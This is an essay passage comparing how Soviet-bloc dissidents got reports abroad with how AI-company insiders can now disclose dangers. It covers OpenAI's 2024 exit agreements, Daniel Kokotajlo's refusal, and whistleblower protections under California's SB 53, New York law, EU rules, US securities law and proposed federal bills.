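Charter 77's organisers arranged publication abroad before they approached their own parliament. They agreed the final text on 18 December 1976 and dated their drafts ten days late to mislead the police. Hans-Peter Riese, a German journalist and friend of the writer Pavel Kohout, coordinated the newspapers, and Czechoslovak émigrés who visited Prague for Christmas helped get the text out. On 6 January the police seized the copy meant for the Federal Assembly. The next day the declaration appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *The Times*, *Le Monde* and *Corriere della Sera*, according to the National Security Archive.

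The Charter reached foreign readers almost three weeks after its final draft and one day after the police intercepted it, whereas the Chronicle often took months. The Charter was faster partly because it was short and its organisers needed to get it out only once. A bulletin with hundreds of names took much longer to translate and annotate.

News of later arrests needed a more regular route. In London, Jan Kavan's Palach Press, founded by Czech and English journalists in February 1976, supplied documents to Western media. In Vienna, Ivan Medek did similar work by telephone.

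Medek had been a music editor in Prague and was a founding member of VONS. His employer dismissed him for signing the Charter. He then worked as a hospital orderly, until the hospital dismissed him because he might influence the patients. In May 1978 secret policemen blindfolded him, drove him to a remote game park and beat him unconscious. *Tisková služba Ivana Medka, služba domovu* (Hanáková, 2016) describes how he emigrated that August with a clear idea of how he could help VONS from abroad.

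People in Czechoslovakia rang Medek from phone boxes, post offices and their workplaces after hours. They never gave their names, but he knew most of them and recognised their voices. A simple machine recorded up to about 100 minutes, which was barely enough for some of the Charter's documents. Medek and his wife Helena typed out the recordings and sent them to news agencies, émigré magazines and human rights organisations. They also needed some originals to check the wording, and these came from Prague by post. Helena taught the piano, and her colleagues let the envelopes be sent to their addresses without knowing what was inside.

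Radio Free Europe, Radio Liberty's sister station for Eastern Europe, would not give Medek a staff job but accepted his contributions. He began working for Voice of America in December 1978 and later also reported for the BBC, Deutsche Welle and Vatican Radio. These stations broadcast the news back to Czechoslovakia.

The telephone had an advantage over a vehicle, because a vehicle could carry papers that incriminated other people. On 27 April 1981 border guards stopped a van that Kavan had sent from London with two French citizens and a load of banned literature. According to Hanáková, it also contained address labels for Czech readers of an émigré magazine, though Kavan always denied that it held any addresses. The police detained about thirty people in Prague, Brno and Bratislava, and prosecutors opened subversion cases against twelve. The arrests disrupted many routes out of the country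 and reduced Palach Press's activity, and more people then turned to Medek for news.

The telephone was not secure either. Věra Vránová, a VONS member who worked at a post office, often dictated long documents to Vienna. Petr Uhl remembered watching her read the same text to Kavan on one telephone and to Medek on another. After 1989 it emerged that she had agreed to work for the secret police the day after VONS was founded. VONS wanted the world to hear its communiqués, so she could do much less harm by revealing their contents than by revealing who had prepared them. Medek's test of recognising the voice protected him against a stranger with a false story, but not against a colleague who was an informer.

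### The boomerang pattern

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this kind of campaign a "boomerang pattern" in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). A group that cannot get its own government to respond sends information to allies abroad. The allies then press that government, directly or through their own governments and international organisations.

Charter 77 followed the pattern closely. After newspapers published the declaration, the US State Department commented on it on 26 January and urged all signatories of the Helsinki Final Act to deplore human rights violations. Congressman Dante Fascell had the full text printed in the Congressional Record. On 8 February, the CIA reported that the Czechoslovak authorities were reluctant to indict dissidents for anything directly linked to the Charter. It also thought the Charter could cause the Soviet Union serious problems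 as the Belgrade review conference approached.

The pattern requires three things:

- **A trusted carrier.** Somebody must get the information out accurately, and people abroad must believe it.
- **An ally with leverage.** The ally must be able to give or withhold something the government wants, such as trade, or to embarrass it over a promise.
- **A target that cares.** The government must want that thing more than it wants to continue the abuse.

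A carrier needs an audience as well as a text. *Het Parool* was the first to publish Sakharov's essay, two weeks before the *New York Times*, but few people outside the Netherlands read Dutch. Some Western scholars who were potential allies avoided citing samizdat because the Soviet authorities might refuse them visas and their Soviet colleagues might break off contact.

Czechoslovakia's leaders cared about their reputation, but not enough to stop repressing dissidents. On 11 October 1979 the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that the Charter had drawn Western attention to the regime's repression. The crackdown on dissidents had set back the regime's search for international acceptance and caused Moscow some embarrassment. The bureau still called the movement's prospects "bleak", because the regime had the necessary means of coercion and would use them if threatened. Eleven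 days later the trial of Havel, Uhl and four other VONS members began.

Publicity abroad could also inform the public at home and encourage a prisoner's friends, even when it failed to free the prisoner. A listener in Brno could learn from foreign radio that the police had arrested somebody in Prague, whether or not the leaders ignored protests from Washington. Josef Josten, who ran a British committee supporting VONS, sent Medek copies of articles about its campaigns so that the people concerned would know that others were working for them.

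### Did the stations serve Western policy?

A reader could object that Western governments broadcast samizdat because it damaged an enemy. The CIA secretly funded Radio Liberty and Radio Free Europe until the early 1970s, when Congress began to pay for them openly. A Soviet citizen could reasonably wonder about the motives behind the broadcasts.

Soviet propagandists claimed that Radio Liberty wrote the samizdat texts itself. In a 1985 book, the Novosti press agency wrote that much of the material could be stamped "Made in RL". In 1973 the magazine *Ogonek* had attributed a political programme by anonymous Soviet democrats to the station. But the Herzen Foundation in Amsterdam had published that programme in 1970, and the station had worked from a photocopy of the brochure. Some of the programme's authors are now known, and they were living in the Soviet Union.

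Historians still disagree about how the stations obtained their material. Friederike Kind-Kovács describes a system of illegal circulation with agents on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Corti rejects this and says the samizdat unit never tried to get texts directly from the Soviet Union. He knew the unit well but has an interest in defending it. His denial does not cover everything others at the stations may have done.

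A station can also mislead its listeners by leaving things out, which is a more serious problem. According to the introduction to Corti's paper, Voice of America would not broadcast Soviet samizdat at the time. The station also gave in to official pressure not to broadcast longer extracts from *The Gulag Archipelago*, Alexander Solzhenitsyn's history of the labour camps, while Presidents Nixon and Ford were seeking better relations with Moscow. Radio Liberty broadcast the book without restrictions. The same government funded both stations, so its interests evidently did not always favour publishing Soviet abuses.

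The Chronicle's plain style and the checks in Munich partly answered the objection. If an announcer read the full text of a report about a named prisoner, listeners could check the details, as readers of the typescript could, without having to trust the station's opinion of the Soviet Union. The writers were also Soviet citizens who had risked punishment at home, so they were harder to dismiss as émigrés in foreign pay.

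Checking each report for accuracy could not ensure a fair selection. A station could report Soviet trials accurately and say nothing about its own government's abuses. Sending the same text to several outlets helped, because Vatican Radio, the BBC and Voice of America would not all have the same reasons for ignoring a story. Even a friendly outlet could restrict circulation. Chalidze claimed exclusive Western rights to the Chronicle, and Radio Liberty agreed to keep its annotated edition for internal use, although other publishers continued to issue their own editions.

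### Who carries an AI insider's claims?

Journalists, rival companies and advocacy groups also have their own interests. TIME published a sympathetic profile of Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Right to Warn letter, and disclosed below the article that it had a licensing agreement with OpenAI. The agreement did not stop TIME from publishing the profile, but readers cannot know whether it has affected other stories.

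Kelsey Piper reported on OpenAI's exit agreements for a section of Vox that had started with grant funding. She told McKenzie, in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, that the grants were meant to let the section write about whatever mattered most, with less concern for its audience. That probably made it easier to cover AI in 2018, when the subject was unfashionable. But donors also have opinions about what matters, and readers may want to know who they are.

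A rival company has a more obvious motive. Dario and Daniela Amodei criticised Sam Altman's conduct after they left OpenAI, and Dario became chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor. According to Fortune, which cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, they described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". They had worked closely with him and were in a position to know, but Anthropic could also gain customers and staff if people believed them.

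Rivals may also have the same fault. Anthropic's standard severance agreements contained non-disparagement terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the existing ones, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Before then, Anthropic would have had a reason to avoid the subject however badly OpenAI behaved. Giving a rival confidential information also makes it easier for an employer to accuse the employee of stealing trade secrets.

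Advocacy groups such as the Midas Project and AIWI want stricter rules for AI companies, and an alarming disclosure helps their case. They could answer the objection much as Dornan's unit did, by publishing the whole document wherever that is safe and keeping it separate from their own commentary. They should also disclose their main donors and report facts that help the company. An insider can reduce the risk of selective reporting by giving the same material to two publishers with different interests, though each extra person who handles it adds another risk of a leak.

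### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's treatment of departing employees is a rare AI case in which we can trace both publication outside the company and its effect back inside. The company paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which worked much like shares. These vested, meaning that employees earned them gradually. People in the technology industry generally regard vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already received.

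OpenAI gave departing employees a general release to sign. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that it also forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) reproduces text requiring them to keep its terms "completely confidential" and to do so "now and forever". Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Those who signed received nothing new in return and only kept what they had already earned.

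The company's letter allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox examined, the documents expired after seven. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review the agreement, a representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Another former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and warned instead that he might not be able to sell them.

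This second threat was nearly as powerful. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could sell their units only at occasional sales it organised, called tender offers. Suppose a former employee has units worth $2 million on paper, but OpenAI excludes her from every sale. The company can truthfully say that it has never taken away any of her units, but she cannot sell them to buy a house.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

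Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign because he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he did not yet know what he would say. On 11 May he explained this on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion that the user simeon_c had started. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

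Another user asked whether he meant that his family had only $15 left for every $85 of equity he gave up, and he said yes. The press estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, so the family would have kept roughly $300,000 to $350,000.

Kokotajlo's refusal mattered because of the secrecy clause. Anyone who signed could not warn colleagues about the agreement without breaking it, so current employees might not learn of it until they resigned. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, but he could say that he had refused to sign a new one and what refusing might cost him.

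In the same discussion, simeon_c proposed that donors who support AI safety repay part of his loss, to encourage others to refuse. Another user thought paying for a lawsuit would be better, since a ruling could help former employees who would never hear about the donors. A lawsuit also seems better for the credibility of future whistleblowers. If donors regularly paid people who fell out with OpenAI, the company could say its critics had a financial motive, much as Soviet newspapers said of émigrés at Radio Liberty.

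### Five days in May

Piper's first report appeared on 17 May. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. A spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

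The next day Altman apologised. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published the documents. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign within 60 days to keep vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, that gave the company several ways to take back equity or prevent its sale. One clause let the company reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". The signatures make it much harder to believe that junior staff had put the threat in by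 accident, though they do not prove that Altman had read or remembered every clause.

That evening, five days after the first report, OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. If OpenAI kept its promise about vested equity, Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end, though he could not have counted on this when he refused.

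The news became public through LessWrong and then Vox. The most important allies were probably OpenAI's own employees. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company after the first article, and equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay. Employees could leave, and new recruits could ask for more cash if they no longer trusted the equity. OpenAI, then valued at about $80 billion, needed both groups. Outside publication brought the news back to people whom the secrecy clause had kept uninformed, as Radio Liberty's broadcasts had done for Soviet listeners. Unlike those listeners, OpenAI's employees and recruits had leverage over the institution.

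OpenAI has not said that its employees' anger made it change course. Public criticism and the risk of lawsuits could also have done so. Kwon's account suggests that a revision had already begun, but that spring the company was still pressing a departing employee to sign within seven days. Publication therefore probably at least made the change faster and broader.

### What stayed confidential

After the reversal, Kokotajlo and other former employees still could not freely reveal what they had seen at work, because they had confidentiality obligations from when they were hired. One former employee, who had since moved to METR, argued in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that these obligations mattered more than the non-disparagement clauses. A person who learns about a danger inside the company usually cannot describe it without revealing confidential information, so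 a non-disparagement clause adds a further restriction mainly when the criticism rests on public facts. The same person thought that researchers also kept quiet because companies could stop collaborating with them or make life harder for their colleagues.

The releases varied. Some former employees received an email saying that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Another, who had worked there in 2017 and had no equity, was released only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. He noticed that he might still be forbidden to mention the agreement's existence, so he had to ask the company for permission to announce his release. It was also unclear whether an email was legally enough, since the agreement required both parties to sign any change.

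More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, according to an estimate AIWI cites, but only five had publicly confirmed their release. Some commenters suspected that OpenAI had not released people in influential positions, including those who now worked on AI policy. They hoped that if enough people announced their release, silence would suggest that someone was still bound. But with so few announcements, silence was very weak evidence, because most of the people who had been released had evidently said nothing either.

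Piper was confident that the release was widespread. About half a dozen former employees she already knew told her they had received it, she saw no sign that OpenAI had chosen them specially, and she expected to hear from anyone it had left out. The known exceptions were mutual agreements, which covered OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and, she thought, probably Anthropic's leaders. If she is right, some of the people who know most about OpenAI's early management may still be unable to criticise it freely.

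OpenAI also made no firm promise about tender offers. Vox wanted it to commit to not excluding anyone for criticising the company or refusing to sign a document. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

### Why this case was easy to prove

The main evidence was the agreement. Readers did not need to understand machine learning to see that a company was threatening to reclaim pay, and OpenAI could not plausibly claim that its executives' signatures were fabricated. By contrast, Platformer complained that the Right to Warn letter, published less than two weeks later, gave few details of the recklessness it alleged.

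Some departing employees had also kept their objections in writing. OpenAI's staff encouraged them to talk by telephone, but they asked to continue by email. Piper told McKenzie that the emails later helped them get the policy reversed. If they had accepted the calls, the company could have said that they had misunderstood a routine explanation. OpenAI had also sent similar papers to many people, so Piper could compare copies, and a leaked page did not immediately reveal who had leaked it.

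Publishing OpenAI's exit agreements did not endanger the public or reveal technical secrets to competitors. A report on how to defeat a model's safeguards might do both, and the company would then have a legitimate reason to object. The agreements were also easy to fix, since OpenAI could rewrite them without delaying a product.

The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would have a much harder time. Readers would need an expert to interpret the test results, and colleagues might be less useful allies. Losing vested equity would hurt them directly, whereas fixing the safeguards could delay the release and lower the value of their shares. Unless enough of them cared more about the danger than the money, the employee would need an ally, such as a large customer or a regulator, who could make silence cost the company more than a delay.

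## Legal routes for disclosure outside the company

A regulator may be able to make a company hand over its records, which no newspaper or customer can do. Soviet and Czechoslovak dissidents had no such regulator at home, and even the ILO could not make Klebanov's mine hand over its records. An AI company's employee in California can write to the state Attorney General, whom the company does not appoint or pay.

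The letter is only useful if the employee can risk sending it and the official can act on it. Whistleblower laws reduce the risk by forbidding employers to retaliate, but each law covers only certain people, dangers and recipients. Someone who is not covered may have no more protection than if they had called a journalist.

### California's SB 53

California law already protected employees who reported law-breaking to a government agency or a superior. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has added to the violations they can report. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also follow their published safety frameworks and must not mislead anyone about whether they do. Any employee who reasonably believes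 that a company has broken these rules can report it as a breach of the law.

SB 53 also protects some reports of danger when the company has broken no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A person who tests models for dangerous capabilities should qualify. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court might interpret the term to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The institute notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

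The danger must result from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
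- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The threshold concerns the size of the possible disaster, not the expected harm. A 1% chance that a model will cause an accident that kills 1,000 people could count if a court considered 1% "material", even though the expected number of deaths is only ten. A model that was almost certain to kill 40 people would not count. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model that killed hundreds in separate incidents might not count either. A cyberattack that a human directs falls outside the definition, however much damage it does, unless one of the other conditions applies.

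An employee may not know whether a danger meets the legal threshold, since nobody can reliably predict whether an attack on a hospital network would harm 30 people or 60. The law helps by requiring only "reasonable cause to believe", but she would still be risking her job on an estimate.

If the company retaliates, SB 53 makes the employee's case easier to prove. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence. If she wins, she can recover her legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

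The law does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill while narrowing it in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law's safety and transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million. The law still bans companies from silencing covered employees, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that this ban applies to contracts as well as company policies. A developer therefore cannot avoid the ban by putting a broad confidentiality clause in an employment agreement.

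### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers much of what SB 53 leaves out. It protects current and former employees, and many individual contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct causing it is legal. The Institute for Law & AI says that significant harm to one person can be enough. They can report to a supervisor or to a public body, such as a regulator or a legislature. Before going to a public body, an employee must usually try to tell her employer, unless she reasonably fears imminent danger or the destruction of evidence, or believes that her supervisor already knows and will not fix the problem. A court can order reinstatement and lost pay, and punitive damages for malicious retaliation.

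A law like this would suit AI safety staff well, but this one does not apply in California. Most of the relevant employees live there, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act, according to Longterm Wiki. The directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders and suppliers' staff. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, which matters because both members of a couple may work for AI companies.

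People can go straight to a national authority or an EU body, which should normally tell them within three months what it has done. If their employer dismisses them, it must prove that it had a reason other than the report. They can also publish the information and keep their protection if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a tool for confidential reports in November 2025. Protection against retaliation did not apply until some months later, so early users had to rely on anonymity or on other laws. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe the tool in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as the first whistleblowing channel to specialise in AI. Karl Koch of AIWI, one of the co-authors, advised on the tool's design.

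The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of law, not dangers as such. But the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in the EU to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so seriously inadequate safeguards could be a breach. An employee in San Francisco could report them to the European Commission, but she would probably struggle to use a European country's employment law to get her job back from an American company.

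### Securities law and the OpenAI complaint

US securities law protects AI employees who can connect a safety problem to deceiving investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers people at publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud and some other financial offences to a supervisor or the government. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and entitles them to a share of the penalties in successful cases. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold.

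In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC about the company's staff agreements. Wilson and colleagues describe three main allegations: that OpenAI imposed onerous non-disparagement clauses, made employees give up the rewards Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required them to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The employees argued that this broke the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements that year, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

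The complaint was a clever choice because the SEC has no special knowledge of AI models but can assess a contract. A company can break the rule by imposing a restrictive agreement, even if nobody obeys it. Sayidali and colleagues report that one case in the year to September 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. The complaint against OpenAI was still unresolved in June 2025.

The employees also argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues see a weakness in relying on this argument, because a company that made no commitments would not have misled anyone, however dangerous its models were. A careful company could then face more complaints than a reckless one. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, similarly object to protecting only people who report breaches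 of company policy, since this would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies.

### Proposals in Congress

A bill that Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would avoid this difficulty. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. They could report to a regulator, the police, the U.S. Attorney General, any member of Congress, or someone with authority inside the company.

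An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and win back her job, twice her lost pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration. The bill borrows its complaints procedure from aviation law, where it has been slow. Wilson and colleagues report that an investigation prompted by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years, and that he gave his deposition three years after that. Under the bill, an employee could take her case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days.

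Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill, but found several gaps in it. Probably the most serious comes from the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". An employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and a company could point to almost any response in its defence. The company in Bullock and Arnold's example would say that its weak safeguards were its response. The law protecting federal employees who report dangers has no such condition.

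The bill also does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median annual pay of about $557,000 for engineers at Anthropic, of which 44% to 57% is equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and a court decides that "back pay" means salary only, doubling her salary would give her about $557,000 for each year out of work. That is what she would have earned anyway, and she would get nothing for the equity from earlier years that she lost by leaving.

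Researchers on work visas also risk losing the right to stay in the country if their employer withdraws its sponsorship. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these researchers remain and work while their complaint is pending. They also want a rule like the SEC's against agreements that discourage reporting, because the present bill helps only after an employee has decided to speak.

The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In early December it was unclear whether the amendment would be in the final defence bill, so employees could not yet rely on its protections.

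Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the draft would give employees and contractors the same double back pay and reinstatement, but only for reporting breaches of federal AI law. Bullock considers this limit a serious defect, because state laws already protect most reports of law-breaking. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, praises the section for covering the whole industry and banning waivers. Both judgements are reasonable, since the draft gives strong remedies to people who report a narrow range of problems.

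The draft could leave some Californians worse off. For three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws that apply more generally. New York's section 740 would therefore probably survive, but a court might find that the draft overrode SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk. Trahan's office has indicated it may be willing to strengthen the whistleblower section.

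Trahan has since put forward the FRONTIER Act. Its first version would have let any member of the public report an incident confidentially but did not protect whistleblowers, according to the same forum post. Trahan later revised the bill, and it had not become law by 4 December 2026, as Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet".

### A dangerous model and no broken law

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company finds that a user could, with some effort, make a new model attack the computers that run a city's water supply. She expects an attack to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and make perhaps 20 people seriously ill. The company has added safeguards that she thinks are too weak. Unlike the company in Bullock and Arnold's example, it has described its tests accurately and broken no law. She wants to tell a government agency.

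The table compares her position with that of an outside evaluator who found the same problem while testing the model for a non-profit, under an unpaid agreement with the company.

| Law or proposal | The company's employee | The outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| California, including SB 53 | No protection: the harm is too small, a human directs the attack, and there is no breach to report | No protection: not an employee of the company |
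| New York | Probably protected, if she works there | Probably not protected against the company |
| EU directive | Protected only if she reasonably believes that the company has breached the AI Act | Possibly protected on the same condition |
| US securities law | No protection, because the company has not misled investors | No protection, for the same reason |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protected if she can show a specific danger and an inadequate response | Probably not protected, because the company does not pay the evaluator |
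| Great American AI Act draft | No protection | No protection |

The employee would have the best protection in New York, but she probably works in California. She would be much better protected there if the company had published a false statement about following its safety framework, because she could report the statement to the Attorney General as a breach of SB 53, even though the danger itself was below the threshold. Bullock and Arnold's original example may therefore be easier to report now than when they wrote it.

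An employee should be able to report a danger safely even if her company has not lied. But removing every threshold would also cause problems, because almost any product could hurt somebody, and agencies with few AI specialists could receive thousands of vague warnings. Requiring a "substantial and specific" danger seems better than requiring a minimum number of deaths. The employee would have to explain how the harm could happen, but not predict how many people it would affect. Federal courts have also interpreted the phrase for decades in cases about government employees.

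Every American law in the table protects outside evaluators poorly. A company could retaliate by ending an evaluator's access to its models, without dismissing anybody. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting everyone a company has given access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. That would cover the embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic, who may see more of a company's evidence than many of its employees do.

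### Could the officials do anything?

California's Attorney General has shown independence by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules. But the Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour. The institute also thinks both offices need access to more expertise. A covered employee could therefore be fully protected when reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, who could still be unable to order the company to act.

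The federal government has more experts and broader powers, but no agency has established authority over these risks. The government can still act quickly. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock says officials were apparently surprised and had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes. An employee's confidential report might give them more time to prepare, if it reached someone who understood it.

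In comments to California, Bullock and Arnold recommended that the state set up a secure hotline or office for AI disclosures, with procedures for deciding who reads a report and who acts on it. SB 53 lets employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, though the Institute for Law & AI warns that the law does not guarantee anonymity or confidentiality. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports the office has reviewed, without identifying anyone. The summary would be more useful if it also covered what happened after each type of report.

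The EU's AI Office has the most suitable combination of powers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the office handles a difficult report.

An official outside the company's control may still have reasons to avoid a fight with it. The federal government buys AI systems, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. An agency that depends on one company's model might be more willing to investigate a competitor's. Moscow was willing to help Nikolaenko but not Klebanov for a similar reason. An employee may therefore do better to report to both a state Attorney General and a federal agency, if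 the law protects both reports.

### What may rightly stay secret

AI companies have good reason to keep secret not only their training methods and other trade secrets, but also how they guard their models and which exact prompts defeat a safeguard. An employee who published those prompts to prove that a model was dangerous might enable the attack she feared.

She can avoid this by separating the finding from the instructions. Readers of "The safeguards failed in seven of ten tests" learn that there is a problem but not how to exploit it. She could give both the finding and the prompts to a cleared official, one with permission to see sensitive material and a secure place to keep it. The official could have an expert repeat the test and ask the company to fix the model before attackers learned of the weakness. Publication would reach everyone at once and could not be undone. But if the official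 ignored the report, the public might never know it existed.

US trade-secret law reflects this distinction. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, or under seal in a court case, but not those who give it to a newspaper. The protection applies to disclosures made to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so if the evaluator in the example suspects no violation, she may not be protected even when she writes to the right official. She should ask a lawyer before attaching the test log.

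The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would give licensed auditors access to a developer's unredacted records. The developer could impose confidentiality rules on auditors only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Auditors would have to describe any important limit on what they saw. SB 53 similarly lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

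Companies argue that they need broad confidentiality agreements because an employee may not recognise which details are sensitive. For example, a competitor could infer something about a model's size from a remark about how long a test took. This is a fair reason to ask employees to check before they publish, but a much weaker reason to stop them from speaking to an official who has a duty to keep the information secure.

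Broad confidentiality agreements can also silence people whom the law protects. In a survey cited by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee said that using government channels "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed with the company". The employee may have been wrong about the law, but a mistaken belief is enough to stop someone from reporting. A company that wants to protect only its real secrets could list in every agreement the agencies to which staff may speak freely.

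Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect some disclosures to the public. An employee could publish if officials had taken no adequate action within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if reporting through the usual channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Classified information would remain excluded. Their proposal would help an employee whose report an agency had filed away, but she could reasonably believe in a danger that did not exist, and nobody could take back the information once she had published it. A safer rule would let her publish the warning and the evidence that officials had ignored it, but still forbid her to publish instructions for an attack.

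## What the disclosures changed

Legal protection makes it safer to disclose a danger, but the person who takes the risk usually also wants something to change. A disclosure can have at least four kinds of result, and it may achieve one without the others:

1. A reliable record, which lets people find out what happened and gives them reason to believe it.
2. Relief for individuals, such as a prisoner's release or a dismissed employee's reinstatement.
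3. A changed practice, when the institution stops doing the same thing to other people.
4. A changed regime, when the power to decide passes to somebody else.

### How the dissidents did

Dissidents were most successful at producing a record. The Chronicle put out 63 issues, and even the investigators trying to convict Kovalyov accepted more than half of the items they checked. In Czechoslovakia, 45 people served as Charter 77 spokespersons between 1977 and 1992, and a three-volume edition prints 598 documents they signed, according to Devátá, Suk and Tůma's *Charta 77*. The documents covered prisons, health care, schools and the environment. The historian Vilém Prečan, who co-edited the edition, says they were often the only uncensored information about the state of the country. Charter 77 also listed the Czechoslovak laws that conflicted with the UN covenants.

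Samizdat did not keep its audience in Russia. Foreign radio once carried it to tens of millions of Soviet citizens, according to Schram (2025) in *An Award-Winning Historian Reframes Soviet Dissent*. But in an independent poll in 2013, fewer than one in five Russians recognised the name of any dissident, the London Review of Books reports.

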